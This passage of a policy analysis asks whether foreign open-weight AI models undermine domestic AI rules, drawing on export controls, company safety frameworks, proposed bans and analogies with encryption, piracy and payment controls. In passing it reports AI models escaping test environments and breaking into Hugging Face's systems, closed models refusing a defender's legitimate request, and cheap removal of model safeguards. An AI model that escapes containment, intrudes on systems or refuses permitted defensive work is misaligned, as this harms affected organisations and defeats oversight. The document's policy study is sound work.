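*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes Z.ai's launch on 13 June as the market's response to the directive and says the timing was no coincidence. It also includes in that response a model from Rio de Janeiro's city government, built on Alibaba's Qwen and published a day later, and Fugu Ultra, from the Japanese laboratory Sakana.

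Z.ai could not have trained and tested GLM-5.2 overnight, so the model was not a response to the American controls, and its release probably wasn't either. Willison's (2026) *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* records that only paying subscribers got the model on 13 June and that the weights followed three days later. Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* notes that Z.ai had launched its previous model in similar stages in March. At most, Z.ai could have moved the date by a few days or changed its advertising. Sakana's advertising did refer to the controls, promising "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". That is evidence that Sakana expected customers to worry about American controls, but not that customers switched.

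Customers who had lost Fable 5 had a better substitute than GLM-5.2 in Opus 4.8, which was available throughout, including to foreigners. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes a test of writing business documents in which Fable 5 scored 1,587 points, Opus 4.8 scored 1,356 and GLM-5.2 scored 1,266. Customers who wanted the best remaining model did not need to leave Anthropic. Apart from its price, the stronger reason to choose GLM-5.2 was that no government could switch off a downloaded copy.

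No published data show how many of Fable 5's users moved during the suspension, or where they went. The nearest figures come from the model marketplace OpenRouter, where Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models' share of usage among the leading models rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% in 2026. That rise began some eighteen months before the directive, so most of it must have other causes. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that OpenRouter's three most popular models in October were all Chinese. By then Moonshot had released the much stronger Kimi K3, so any lasting effect of the June directive is hard to separate from the effect of a better product.

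Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, so few companies can have come to depend on it. To measure displacement, a researcher would need daily records from Anthropic's customers, covering all their suppliers, for the weeks before, during and after the suspension. A lasting move to downloaded Chinese weights would matter far more for foreign competition than a temporary move to Opus 4.8, but OpenRouter would not record it if the company ran the model on its own servers.

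### Standards that fall when somebody else releases a model

Anthropic's defence in June was an argument about marginal risk. The idea became prominent in American policy through a December 2023 paper by researchers at Stanford and Princeton. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, the researchers wanted policymakers to compare the risks of an open model with those of closed models and older tools such as web search. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, applied this standard to open-weight models. It recommended that the government gather evidence and prepare to act, but not restrict them yet.

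The models NTIA considered are long out of date, but its standard is still influential. The standard's weakness is that the amount of risk it permits depends on what others have already released.

Suppose criminals use existing models to carry out 100 attacks a year, and a regulator allows any release that would add no more than 5%. The first new model adds five attacks, so the regulator compares the second with a baseline of 105. If each later model also adds 5%, there are about 180 attacks a year after twelve releases, even though every release met the standard. A foreign model can raise the baseline even faster. If one raises it from 100 to 150, an equally capable domestic model might add only one or two attacks and would pass, although it would have failed before the foreign release.

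A regulator could prevent this drift by fixing the baseline at a set date. It would then have to block domestic models that add almost no risk, which is the kind of futile rule the marginal-risk standard is meant to avoid. A limit on total risk has the same problem if foreign releases use it up. Neither method lets a regulator control foreign supply, but both keep the total risk visible.

After the June episode, Anthropic proposed a similar standard for judging jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. It has four criteria: how much capability the technique adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use in a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first score is low if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can already do the same. The same jailbreak could therefore score lower each time a developer publishes a better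 open model. This is sensible for deciding which problem to fix first, but less suitable for deciding how much total risk is acceptable.

Several developers have written the idea into their own safety frameworks. When OpenAI announced its revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The conditions were that OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

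The last condition offers little protection if the other developer publishes open weights, because users can easily strip the safeguards from such a model, and almost any safeguard is stronger than none. The judgment about overall risk therefore matters most, and OpenAI makes that judgment about its own product.

Under its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, "because the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised in that case to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's 2025 framework tested whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model no longer meets that test once a foreign model makes the same catastrophe possible.

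These clauses apply equally to a rival in San Francisco and one in Beijing. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so a developer that lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause in its plan would probably still be following the plan. In that case, a release abroad could reduce what the law requires in practice without any change to the statute.

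Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its unilateral commitment to pause training or deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The competitor clause had already let it lower those requirements in some cases. The new policy also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

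This is documented evidence that competition weakened a safety rule, though the rule was a company's promise rather than a law. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of foreign models, because in February Anthropic's closest competitors were American and leading Chinese models were several months behind. Anthropic also cited the lack of government regulation and the difficulty of meeting its strictest requirements alone. A US law that bound all American developers would have addressed much of the concern about competitors. Anthropic called for one in July, saying that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing.

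### Do rules only handicap domestic firms?

People who oppose domestic rules often argue that the rules slow home developers and raise their costs while foreign developers carry on as before. They say customers then move to foreign models, so the harm the rules were meant to prevent continues, and the country loses an industry and some influence over how the technology develops. The national security version of the argument is that a country that slows its own laboratories lets a rival take the lead.

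The June 2026 directive is the best example for this argument, because it took an American product away from every customer without notice. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) summarises the complaints that followed. But an abrupt withdrawal is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary regulation, such as requirements to test models or report accidents. Kitson also says that companies such as Coinbase and Shopify had adopted Chinese models mainly to cut costs. Removing a testing rule would do little to close a large price gap.

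The evidence is better that safeguards themselves can drive a user to a foreign model. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open model to help contain the attack after leading American closed models refused to process the evidence, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. American developers had chosen these safeguards themselves, but a law that required them to block more requests could have the same effect. Government pressure can add to the problem, as shown by the extra false alarms from the classifier that Anthropic added before the June controls ended.

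A common reply is that China regulates its developers too. Graylin and Rosenwasser list Chinese rules from 2021 on recommendation algorithms, from 2022 on synthetic images and audio, and from 2023 on generative AI. A company must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before it offers a generative AI service to the public. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed registration. Chinese laboratories narrowed the gap with American ones during these years, so review before release does not necessarily prevent rapid progress.

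This counters the claim that China has no rules, but it is less useful to a regulator elsewhere. Many of the Chinese rules concern political content, and they apply to services for the Chinese public. They do not require Z.ai to make its published weights refuse a Korean criminal's requests. Graylin and Rosenwasser also cite Beijing's decision to discourage laboratories from buying American H200 chips as a sign that China is not racing at any cost, but the decision could equally mean that Beijing is preparing for a longer race with its own chips.

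China's rules on releasing AI models could become much more important to other countries. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes an emerging system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China. If Beijing adopted this system, American safeguards would stay effective for longer, because equivalent foreign weights would appear later or not at all. The plans had not stopped releases by November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

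Foreign availability also does not excuse whatever harm a domestic model adds. Anyone claiming equivalence has to demonstrate it for the particular ability at issue, and the June dispute shows how easily people can confuse a minor ability with a major one. A domestic model may also be easier to use, or reach customers who would never have installed a foreign one. Even when a foreign model is certain to catch up, a few months' delay helps if defenders use the time to repair their systems.

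Domestic rules can still govern most ordinary use. Airbnb is often cited as an American company that runs Chinese models, but it told Reuters that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models". The company had reasons to play down its use of Chinese models, and it gave no figures. If its statement is roughly right, rules for American developers still cover most of its AI work, and rules for deployers can cover the rest.

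The competitiveness argument is therefore strongest against burdensome rules on deliberate misuse when an equally capable foreign model is easy to get, and weak against rules that impose little burden and protect people who don't want to avoid them. Critics of regulation often use examples of the first kind to argue against the second.

### Whether to restrict Chinese models

If foreign models undercut American rules, the United States could try to restrict those models. Officials tried this in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources, reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List and drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open models. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and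 accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted to keep regulation light stopped all these plans. A listing would not have stopped downloads, so Axios overstates its effect in saying it would effectively have cut off American access.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the idea. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said companies that stole American technology this way could face sanctions and Entity List designations. Moonshot had already denied the charge, and some researchers doubted that there had been enough time. Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about 18 days before Kimi K3 came out, partly because of the June suspension. That limits how much Moonshot could have copied from Fable 5, but does not rule out some copying or the use of older Claude models.

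The accusation let the administration oppose Moonshot without opposing open models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes this as a new position that could support action against particular Chinese companies without restricting open release.

American companies that use open models quickly organised against restrictions. Nearly 200 start-ups wrote to President Trump on 22 July asking him not to ban Chinese open models. They said a ban would raise their costs and strengthen a few dominant American suppliers. Two days later, 25 companies and organisations published a broader letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signers warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The letter never mentions China, so companies could sign it without defending any Chinese developer. The signers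 conceded that nobody can recall published weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find faults a single company would miss.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) records that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Many signers had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips on which companies run open models, and DoorDash was using Chinese models. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and the support of OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, is harder to explain as simple self-interest. But the signatures show opposition to restrictions in general, not how many signers would have defended access to Kimi K3.

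Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban on open-weight models, while acknowledging that it would protect Anthropic from competition. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) quotes his reason, that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies had repeatedly proposed bans on open models to the administration, but Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated one.

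Amodei's point is right for crime, because a ban would bind DoorDash but not a hacker who already had the file. It is less convincing for the other dangers that worry Congress. In the foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee's November report on Chinese models, the two chairmen also warn about dependence on Chinese suppliers and about developers' influence on products built with their models. Those dangers come through legitimate businesses, which a government can regulate. The chairmen note, for example, that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a model that was free to adopt may become expensive to keep.

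Any ban would also need a workable definition of a Chinese model. An Atlantic Council article lists three cases the definition would have to settle: an American company that runs the software on its own servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, and a version hosted in Europe. A ban that covered Anysphere's Composer 2, which is built on a Moonshot model, might force Anysphere to withdraw its main product. If the ban exempted Composer 2, other companies could avoid it by training a Chinese model a little further and renaming it.

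Some critics of a ban on Chinese models proposed rules that ignore nationality. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests requiring every model to pass safety tests before entering the American market. This would remove the complaint that the rules burden only domestic developers, and it could work for apps, cloud services and business customers. It would not stop a private user from downloading weights that had failed the tests. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

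The US government did much less than it had threatened. Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation (*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A September bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). The House chairmen's recommendations on 20 November had headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running", and none of the headings called for a ban.

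On the same day, Reuters reported that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. Its sources said the aim was to discourage such use without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support. The government itself had used an Alibaba model on a website where people search proposed federal regulations.

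This caution results partly from foreign supply. A restriction would have been easier to impose when few American companies used Chinese models. By July 2026 many did, and they had organised to keep access. A government that waits for a foreign model to become popular before deciding whether to restrict it will face more opposition from its own businesses.

### Changes with other causes

Some of the relaxations of AI rules in 2026 had documented causes other than foreign competition. The EU's AI Omnibus moved the main deadlines for high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025 largely because the technical standards that companies need to comply were late. It was also trying to simplify digital law and make European companies more competitive, so international competition was part of the background,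 but that is very different from relaxing a rule because a particular foreign model has made it useless.

The Omnibus did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models, which Chinese open models undercut most directly. If foreign equivalents had been the main reason for the delay, these would have been the obvious rules to postpone.

The voluntary framework that the White House completed in August is harder to classify. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it covers closed models before release and doesn't restrict open models after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, said this could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". His prediction doesn't explain why officials wrote the framework that way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared domination by a few closed American companies more than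 it feared Chinese competition. If he is right, officials left open models alone mainly to protect domestic competition, and any benefit to Chinese developers was a side effect.

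## Measured comparisons: encryption, piracy and payment controls

Strong foreign AI models are too new for anyone to have measured their long-term effect on how well domestic rules work. Governments and companies have spent longer trying to control encryption, pirated films, counterfeit goods and anonymous payments, all of which people could get from abroad, and researchers have measured some of the results.

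### Encryption export limits

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Compared with a 40-bit key, a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many.

In the early 1990s, the United States classed encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition and controlled its export. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* describes how the Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996. Commerce then allowed exports of 56-bit products if the manufacturer planned to add recovery features, which let someone other than the user obtain the key. Major browsers came in two versions, with stronger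 encryption for Americans than for users elsewhere.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in June 1999, 149 more than in December 1997. The researchers searched for products through specialist mailing lists, trade publications and the web. At least 167, about a fifth, used algorithms they classed as strong. This showed that foreigners could get strong encryption, since a buyer needs only one good product, but the researchers did not measure how many people used any of the products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, paid for part of the work, and two of the researchers worked for an American security company.

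Their report gives a good example of displacement. German banks could not get strong encryption in the Netscape or Microsoft browsers, so a new German company, Brokat, sold it to them. Within about four years, Brokat had half of the European internet banking market, and encryption made up no more than 10% of its revenue. The export limit had helped it win customers who then bought its other software. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold an add-on that gave 128-bit protection to American browsers that the export rules had limited to 40 bits. People now strip the safeguards from open-weight models in much the same way.

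The 1999 count cannot show that export limits did nothing to reduce the worldwide availability of encryption, because nobody knows what people abroad would have used without the limits. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) nevertheless describes the count as proof that the limits had no such effect. Brokat's history suggests that the limits increased the number of separate foreign products while keeping strong encryption out of the software that most people used.

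Both sides of the dispute thought the export controls had an effect. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets and that the controls may have discouraged its makers from improving security. The agencies had an interest in showing that their policy worked. But *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999), from GILC, a coalition that opposed the controls, also called them "the most powerful obstacle" to the spread of encryption.

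Weak "export-grade" encryption outlasted the export rules because many websites and browsers kept supporting its short keys so that they could still connect to old software. In 2015 researchers demonstrated two attacks, FREAK and Logjam, in which someone who could interfere with a connection tricked up-to-date software into using those keys. The victims could include Americans, whom the export limits had never covered. A control that changes the default can therefore shape what people use for years, even if most of them can escape it in principle.

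### Did foreign products end the limits?

The Clinton administration announced a major relaxation of encryption export controls on 16 September 1999, three months after Hoffman and colleagues published their count. The new rules of January 2000 no longer tried to limit the mass market. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), they kept a review before sale, reporting after export, and a licence process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and "nations of concern".

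Foreign competition was one of the arguments for change. According to a senator at a U.S. Senate hearing, the PROTECT Act, a 1999 bill, would have allowed exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products were equally strong. The bill cleared a committee but went no further.

But availability alone does not explain the timing. An earlier survey by some of the same researchers had been counting foreign products since 1993 and had found 656 by the end of 1997, yet the limits remained. By 1999 online commerce was growing fast, and businesses wanted strong encryption to protect it. The government was also facing lawsuits, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* covers several court rulings on whether the limits violated free speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled against the licensing of encryption source code, though it later agreed to rehear the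 case. Foreign products probably made the limits look costly and futile, but the record does not show that they would have ended the limits without the business demand and the lawsuits.

The argument returned in the 2010s, when American and British officials wanted companies to build backdoors into encryption so that police could read suspects' messages. Schneier and colleagues found 865 encryption products, 546 of them from outside the United States. About a third of the foreign products were open source, so anyone could copy and continue them. After TrueCrypt's anonymous developers abandoned the program in 2014, successors appeared in France, Germany and Tanzania.

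Schneier and colleagues concluded that careful criminals would easily switch to foreign products, while a backdoor would mainly affect people who did not care enough to change. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the number of products and did not measure whether anyone switched. The comparison with AI also fails for the people who do not switch. A law requiring a backdoor makes them less safe, whereas good safeguards on an AI model usually make the people who keep using it safer.

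### Blocking pirate websites

Research on film piracy has measured what people do when a state makes foreign supply harder to reach. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of blocking in Britain. Courts ordered the six largest internet providers, which had 98% of the market, to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The pirated films stayed online, and users could still reach them through another site, a copy of the blocked site at a new address, or a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

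The blocks covered almost everyone at once, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. They compared people who had often used the blocked sites with people who had rarely or never done so. If a block changed behaviour, the frequent users should have changed more. For the 2014 block, the researchers had monthly records of visits by 24,620 people, from three months before the block to three months after. For the earlier blocks, the company that tracked users gave the researchers only totals for ten groups.

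| Sites blocked | Effect on other piracy sites | Effect on VPN sites | Effect on paid legal sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2012) | More visits to torrent sites | More visits | No lasting increase |
| 19 (2013) | Fewer visits to file-hosting sites, no fall at torrent sites | More visits | 8% more visits |
| 53 (2014) | Fewer visits | No clear change | 7% to 12% more visits |

Danaher and colleagues think the difference comes from the effort of finding a replacement. A user who lost only The Pirate Bay probably knew another site, but one who lost dozens of sites had to find a new one, learn how it worked and risk malware, which made a paid service more attractive. Fear of the law is a less likely explanation, because it should also have reduced visits to torrent sites in 2013.

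An increase of 7% to 12% meant only about one extra visit per person to a legal site every four to six months. Affected people without a subscription became 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points more likely to start one. The 122 heaviest users still made 78 visits a month to piracy sites after the 2014 block, down from about 264 before it. Some of that fall might have happened without the block.

The results cover only three months after each block, so users may have found new sites later. The increase in legal visits after the 2013 block is less certain than the 2014 increase, because it rests on ten groups and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance under a stricter test. The researchers' centre receives money from the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, but Danaher told TorrentFreak that the centre guarantees his right to publish whatever he finds. TorrentFreak's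 *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports on a newer study by Danaher and others that again found a rise in legal viewing.

Blocking works better against film piracy than it would against foreign AI models, for two reasons. First, people who watch pirated films keep returning for new ones, whereas someone who wants a model's weights only has to download them once. Second, viewers who are blocked from a pirate site can find much the same films on a paid service. A domestic AI model can likewise replace a foreign one for someone who wants help with homework, but not for someone who wants help that the domestic model's safeguards refuse.

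### Cutting off card payments

Shops that advertise through spam email can move their websites across borders in minutes, but they still need somebody to process their customers' card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of this business that was hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from three months of spam and followed them to shops selling medicines, herbal products, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They then placed more than 100 orders, using a different prepaid card for each, and traced the banks that received the money.

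The 76 purchases with usable records led to only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for the shops behind more than 95% of the spam. The researchers could not observe sales, so this figure would give too little weight to a shop that advertised little but sold a lot.

The banks were also the slowest part to replace. A new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and a server about $30 a month. Banks and payment companies commonly hold back 10% of a risky shop's revenue for three to six months to cover possible refunds, so a shop with sales of $100,000 a month could lose up to $60,000 if its bank closed the account.

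Companies soon put the idea into practice. Visa tightened its rules in June 2011, and owners of well-known brands began buying suspicious goods to identify the banks handling the payments. They complained to the card networks, which could fine the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 sales networks over two years that included these complaints. Card sales of counterfeit software collapsed. Online pharmacies suffered less, though some closed and others lost orders or turned to riskier ways of taking payment. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a less careful campaign against the pharmacies.

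Stefan Savage, who worked on both studies, told Krebs on Security (2012) that one software company had pursued every bank behind the test purchases so quickly that the market for pirated brand-name software almost shut down overnight. McCoy and colleagues had no comparison group, but such a sudden collapse is hard to explain without the complaints.

The sellers adapted. USENIX's description of a later conference talk, *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, reports that new middlemen were processing cards for sellers of counterfeit goods and had become essential to the sellers' profits. The controls raised the sellers' costs, but brand owners had to keep making test purchases and complaints as the sellers changed banks.

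Payment controls are a good way to act against foreign AI services that charge by card, including some of the "nudify" websites that have survived removal from the app stores. They are poorly suited to open weights, because a developer that gives its model away has no sales to block, and neither does a criminal who downloads the model and makes money in some other way.

### Sanctions on Tornado Cash

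Tornado Cash is a program that makes cryptocurrency harder to trace. It runs on a blockchain, a public record of transactions maintained by many independent computers. Users put money into a shared pool, and anyone who has the key to a deposit can withdraw it later through any account, according to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Outsiders can see the deposits and withdrawals but cannot easily match them. No company holds the money, and nobody could switch off the main pools.

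In early 2022, hackers from North Korea's Lazarus Group stole more than $600 million in cryptocurrency from a project called Ronin and sent stolen funds through Tornado Cash. On 8 August the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the program itself, which made it illegal for Americans to use.

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024) compared activity before and after the announcement. Transaction volume and user diversity fell immediately and stayed lower, but in most pools, net flows (deposits minus withdrawals) later recovered and exceeded their earlier level. Net flows can rise even when volume falls. For example, if a pool goes from receiving $100 and paying out $95 a day to receiving $50 and paying out $40, its volume more than halves but its net flow doubles. The recovery in net flows therefore shows that some people still trusted the program with their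 money, but not that as many people used it.

The sanctions also affected the operators who add transactions to the blockchain. Brownworth and colleagues found that the share of new entries from operators who did not cooperate with the sanctions rose over time, while fewer and fewer operators handled Tornado Cash transactions. Nobody could switch the program off, but it came to depend on fewer operators than its design suggested. Cooperation seemed to depend largely on how clear the law was and whether the Treasury had the authority to act.

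In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury lacked the authority to sanction code used by Tornado Cash. The sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, and the court held that a program nobody can own or change is not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025. Sanctions on published model weights might face a similar objection, although a developer that licenses its weights has a better claim to own them than anyone has to such a program.

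Published weights would probably withstand sanctions better than Tornado Cash did. Tornado Cash needs operators to process every transaction, and it hides money less well when few people use it. A downloaded model needs no operators and works just as well if only one person has it. Researchers could also count Tornado Cash transactions on the public blockchain, but no such record exists for models on private machines.

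### When controls worked

The counterfeit software campaign had the largest measured effect. The sellers depended on a few banks, which had far more to lose than the business was worth to them. The British courts also needed to order only six internet providers to act, but the 2012 block of The Pirate Bay failed because users had plenty of other pirate sites. A regulator therefore needs a small number of intermediaries and must close enough of the alternatives at the same time. Removing one altered model from one hosting site is more like blocking The Pirate Bay alone than blocking 53 sites at once.

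A legal substitute also seems to help. The best evidence is the move to paid streaming in Britain. McCoy and colleagues' main results are less useful here because they do not show whether people who had bought counterfeit software went on to buy real licences. For AI, this suggests that a government can keep more ordinary users under its rules if domestic models are cheap, good and rarely refuse harmless requests.

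Controls were least effective against determined users of code that anyone could copy. Export limits did not stop a foreign bank from buying strong encryption, and no backdoor law could have removed TrueCrypt's successors from the internet.

### How far compute makes AI different

An ordinary home computer could run strong encryption in 1999, but today's home computers cannot run the largest AI models. A model with a trillion weights, compressed to half a byte each, takes up about 500 gigabytes of memory. Most people who want to use one must rent powerful computers or pay a company that hosts the model. Governments can regulate these intermediaries, which they never had with encryption software, and relatively few countries host them. Gomes cites a 2024 count in which 30 countries had public cloud regions offering the specialised chips that large models need, and nearly half of those regions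 were in the United States or China.

The need for compute restricts large operations more than small ones. Someone running millions of fraudulent conversations needs a lot of compute, which a cloud company may notice. A single attack can be very cheap, like the $1.19 run with DeepSeek V4 Pro in the AI Security Institute's simulated network. A criminal can pay that to any host that will accept the money, so a government would need cooperation from hosts in many countries to prevent it.

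The advantage also shrinks over time for any given capability. Gomes cites estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, with about 40 typical of mid-range tests. At that middle rate, work that costs $1,000 now would cost $25 in a year. Lower prices alone do not put a model on a home computer, but smaller models are also improving. One with 8 billion weights, compressed in the same way, takes only 4 gigabytes, and free tools already let people run such models without a cloud company. Once a model of that size can do something dangerous, controlling that ability becomes much like controlling encryption.

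The frontier will probably stay in large data centres for longer, and this matters more for AI than it did for encryption. People who adopted a good 128-bit cipher in 1999 had little need for a stronger one later, but someone who attacks computer systems with last year's AI model may face defenders who have this year's. Even a determined user of copied weights can therefore fall behind.

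## Feasibility studies: which controls still reach the activity

A regulator that cannot reach a foreign developer can still act on those in its own jurisdiction who host the model, rent out the computers that run it, build it into products or own systems it might attack. Researchers have catalogued these controls, but hardly anyone has measured how much misuse they prevent, so the case for most of them rests on judgement.

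### What one country can require

*Beyond Training* (September 2026) classifies twenty mechanisms that work while a model is running. Its author, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester, read the May 2026 product documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon to see which mechanisms the companies already offered. Ansari rated fifteen as deployable, meaning that a major supplier has the basic technology in commercial use. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms, agreed with Ansari on five and was one step more cautious about the other two.

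Ansari then counted sixteen mechanisms that a single government could use through its own law, seven as main tools and nine in support.

| Purpose | Main tools | Supporting tools | Not usable yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Usage counts for each request; customer identity and request logs | Counts of hidden reasoning; records of which region served a request | Classifying work by which parts of the model it activates; energy use per request |
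| Verification | None | Proof from secure hardware of which model ran; signed records of an agent's actions; reports of capability tests; logs of retrieved sources; visible reasoning | Mathematical proof of how the model produced an answer; a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Enforcement | Access licences; output filters; limits on where a model runs; rate limits; an off-switch | Rules for agents' actions; sealed environments for their tools | None |

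The sixteen are the fifteen deployable mechanisms plus proof from secure hardware, which Ansari thinks could be ready in two to three years. In effect, a country can require what large suppliers already sell or could soon sell, so its regulator does not have to wait for new inventions. But Ansari did not test whether any of these products stops misuse.

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would work against different opponents. Thirteen of the twenty were adequate against a user with few resources, six against a better-equipped one, and three against a user with the resources of a state. None was adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines. Ansari concedes that domestic rules do not reach a foreign provider that sells nothing in the country, and that a determined actor can move the computation abroad instead of complying. Someone who runs open weights on a laptop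 can avoid the controls without going abroad, because no supplier is involved.

The survey is more encouraging about open models hosted by a third party. Retraining a model can remove the refusals built into its weights, but not the host's separate filters, usage limits or account suspensions. A regulator therefore has some power over even an altered model, as long as the user needs a host within the regulator's reach.

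### Taking models off hosting sites

A government can order sites such as Hugging Face to remove a model's weights and forbid cloud companies to offer it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, wants all highly capable models, open or closed, to go through a safety review, with a ban on those that fail, though he thinks banning open models as such is a terrible idea. He argues that hosting sites and cloud companies would have to obey, and that a banned model would become as unattractive to ordinary businesses as anything else on the dark web.

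MacCarthy is probably right about businesses, since a company such as DoorDash has lawyers, auditors and other models to choose from. A ban would therefore help with harms that arise in ordinary use. He gives the example of Kimi K3, which security researchers say escaped from its test environment.

His argument is weaker for criminals. He doubts that they could easily get a banned model, because they would need a hosting site or a rented server. But the site can be in China and the server in any country with a willing host, and people who downloaded the weights before the ban still have them. In Britain, blocking one pirate site achieved little while others stayed open.

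MacCarthy replies that governments also ban guns and child abuse images, even though those bans don't stop every criminal. But those bans are easier to enforce than a model ban would be, because guns are physical objects, and most governments forbid the images and help each other's police. China's government encourages developers to publish their models. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and customers are the real enforcement problem, and he looks to cooperation with China to solve it.

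He also argues that open models should not be exempt from review just because their safeguards are easy to remove, since people can remove the safeguards of closed models too. Gomes cites a 2024 study in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, using the company's own customisation service. However, OpenAI can screen the examples or close the service, which nobody can do for a downloaded model.

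A ban could also make use harder to see, because some people would move to unsupervised channels. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that Gomes cites, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned public AI tools. This shows that some employees evade bans, but not how many, because a company counts, however large it is, if a single employee does so. The survey is also weak evidence about criminals, whom nobody was supervising before the ban.

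In the United States, opponents would challenge a ban as a restriction on speech. EFF, a digital-rights group that fought encryption export limits in the 1990s, argues that code is speech and that controls on language models threaten free expression. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that people use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly instruct a machine. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build free-speech protections into any licensing scheme regardless.

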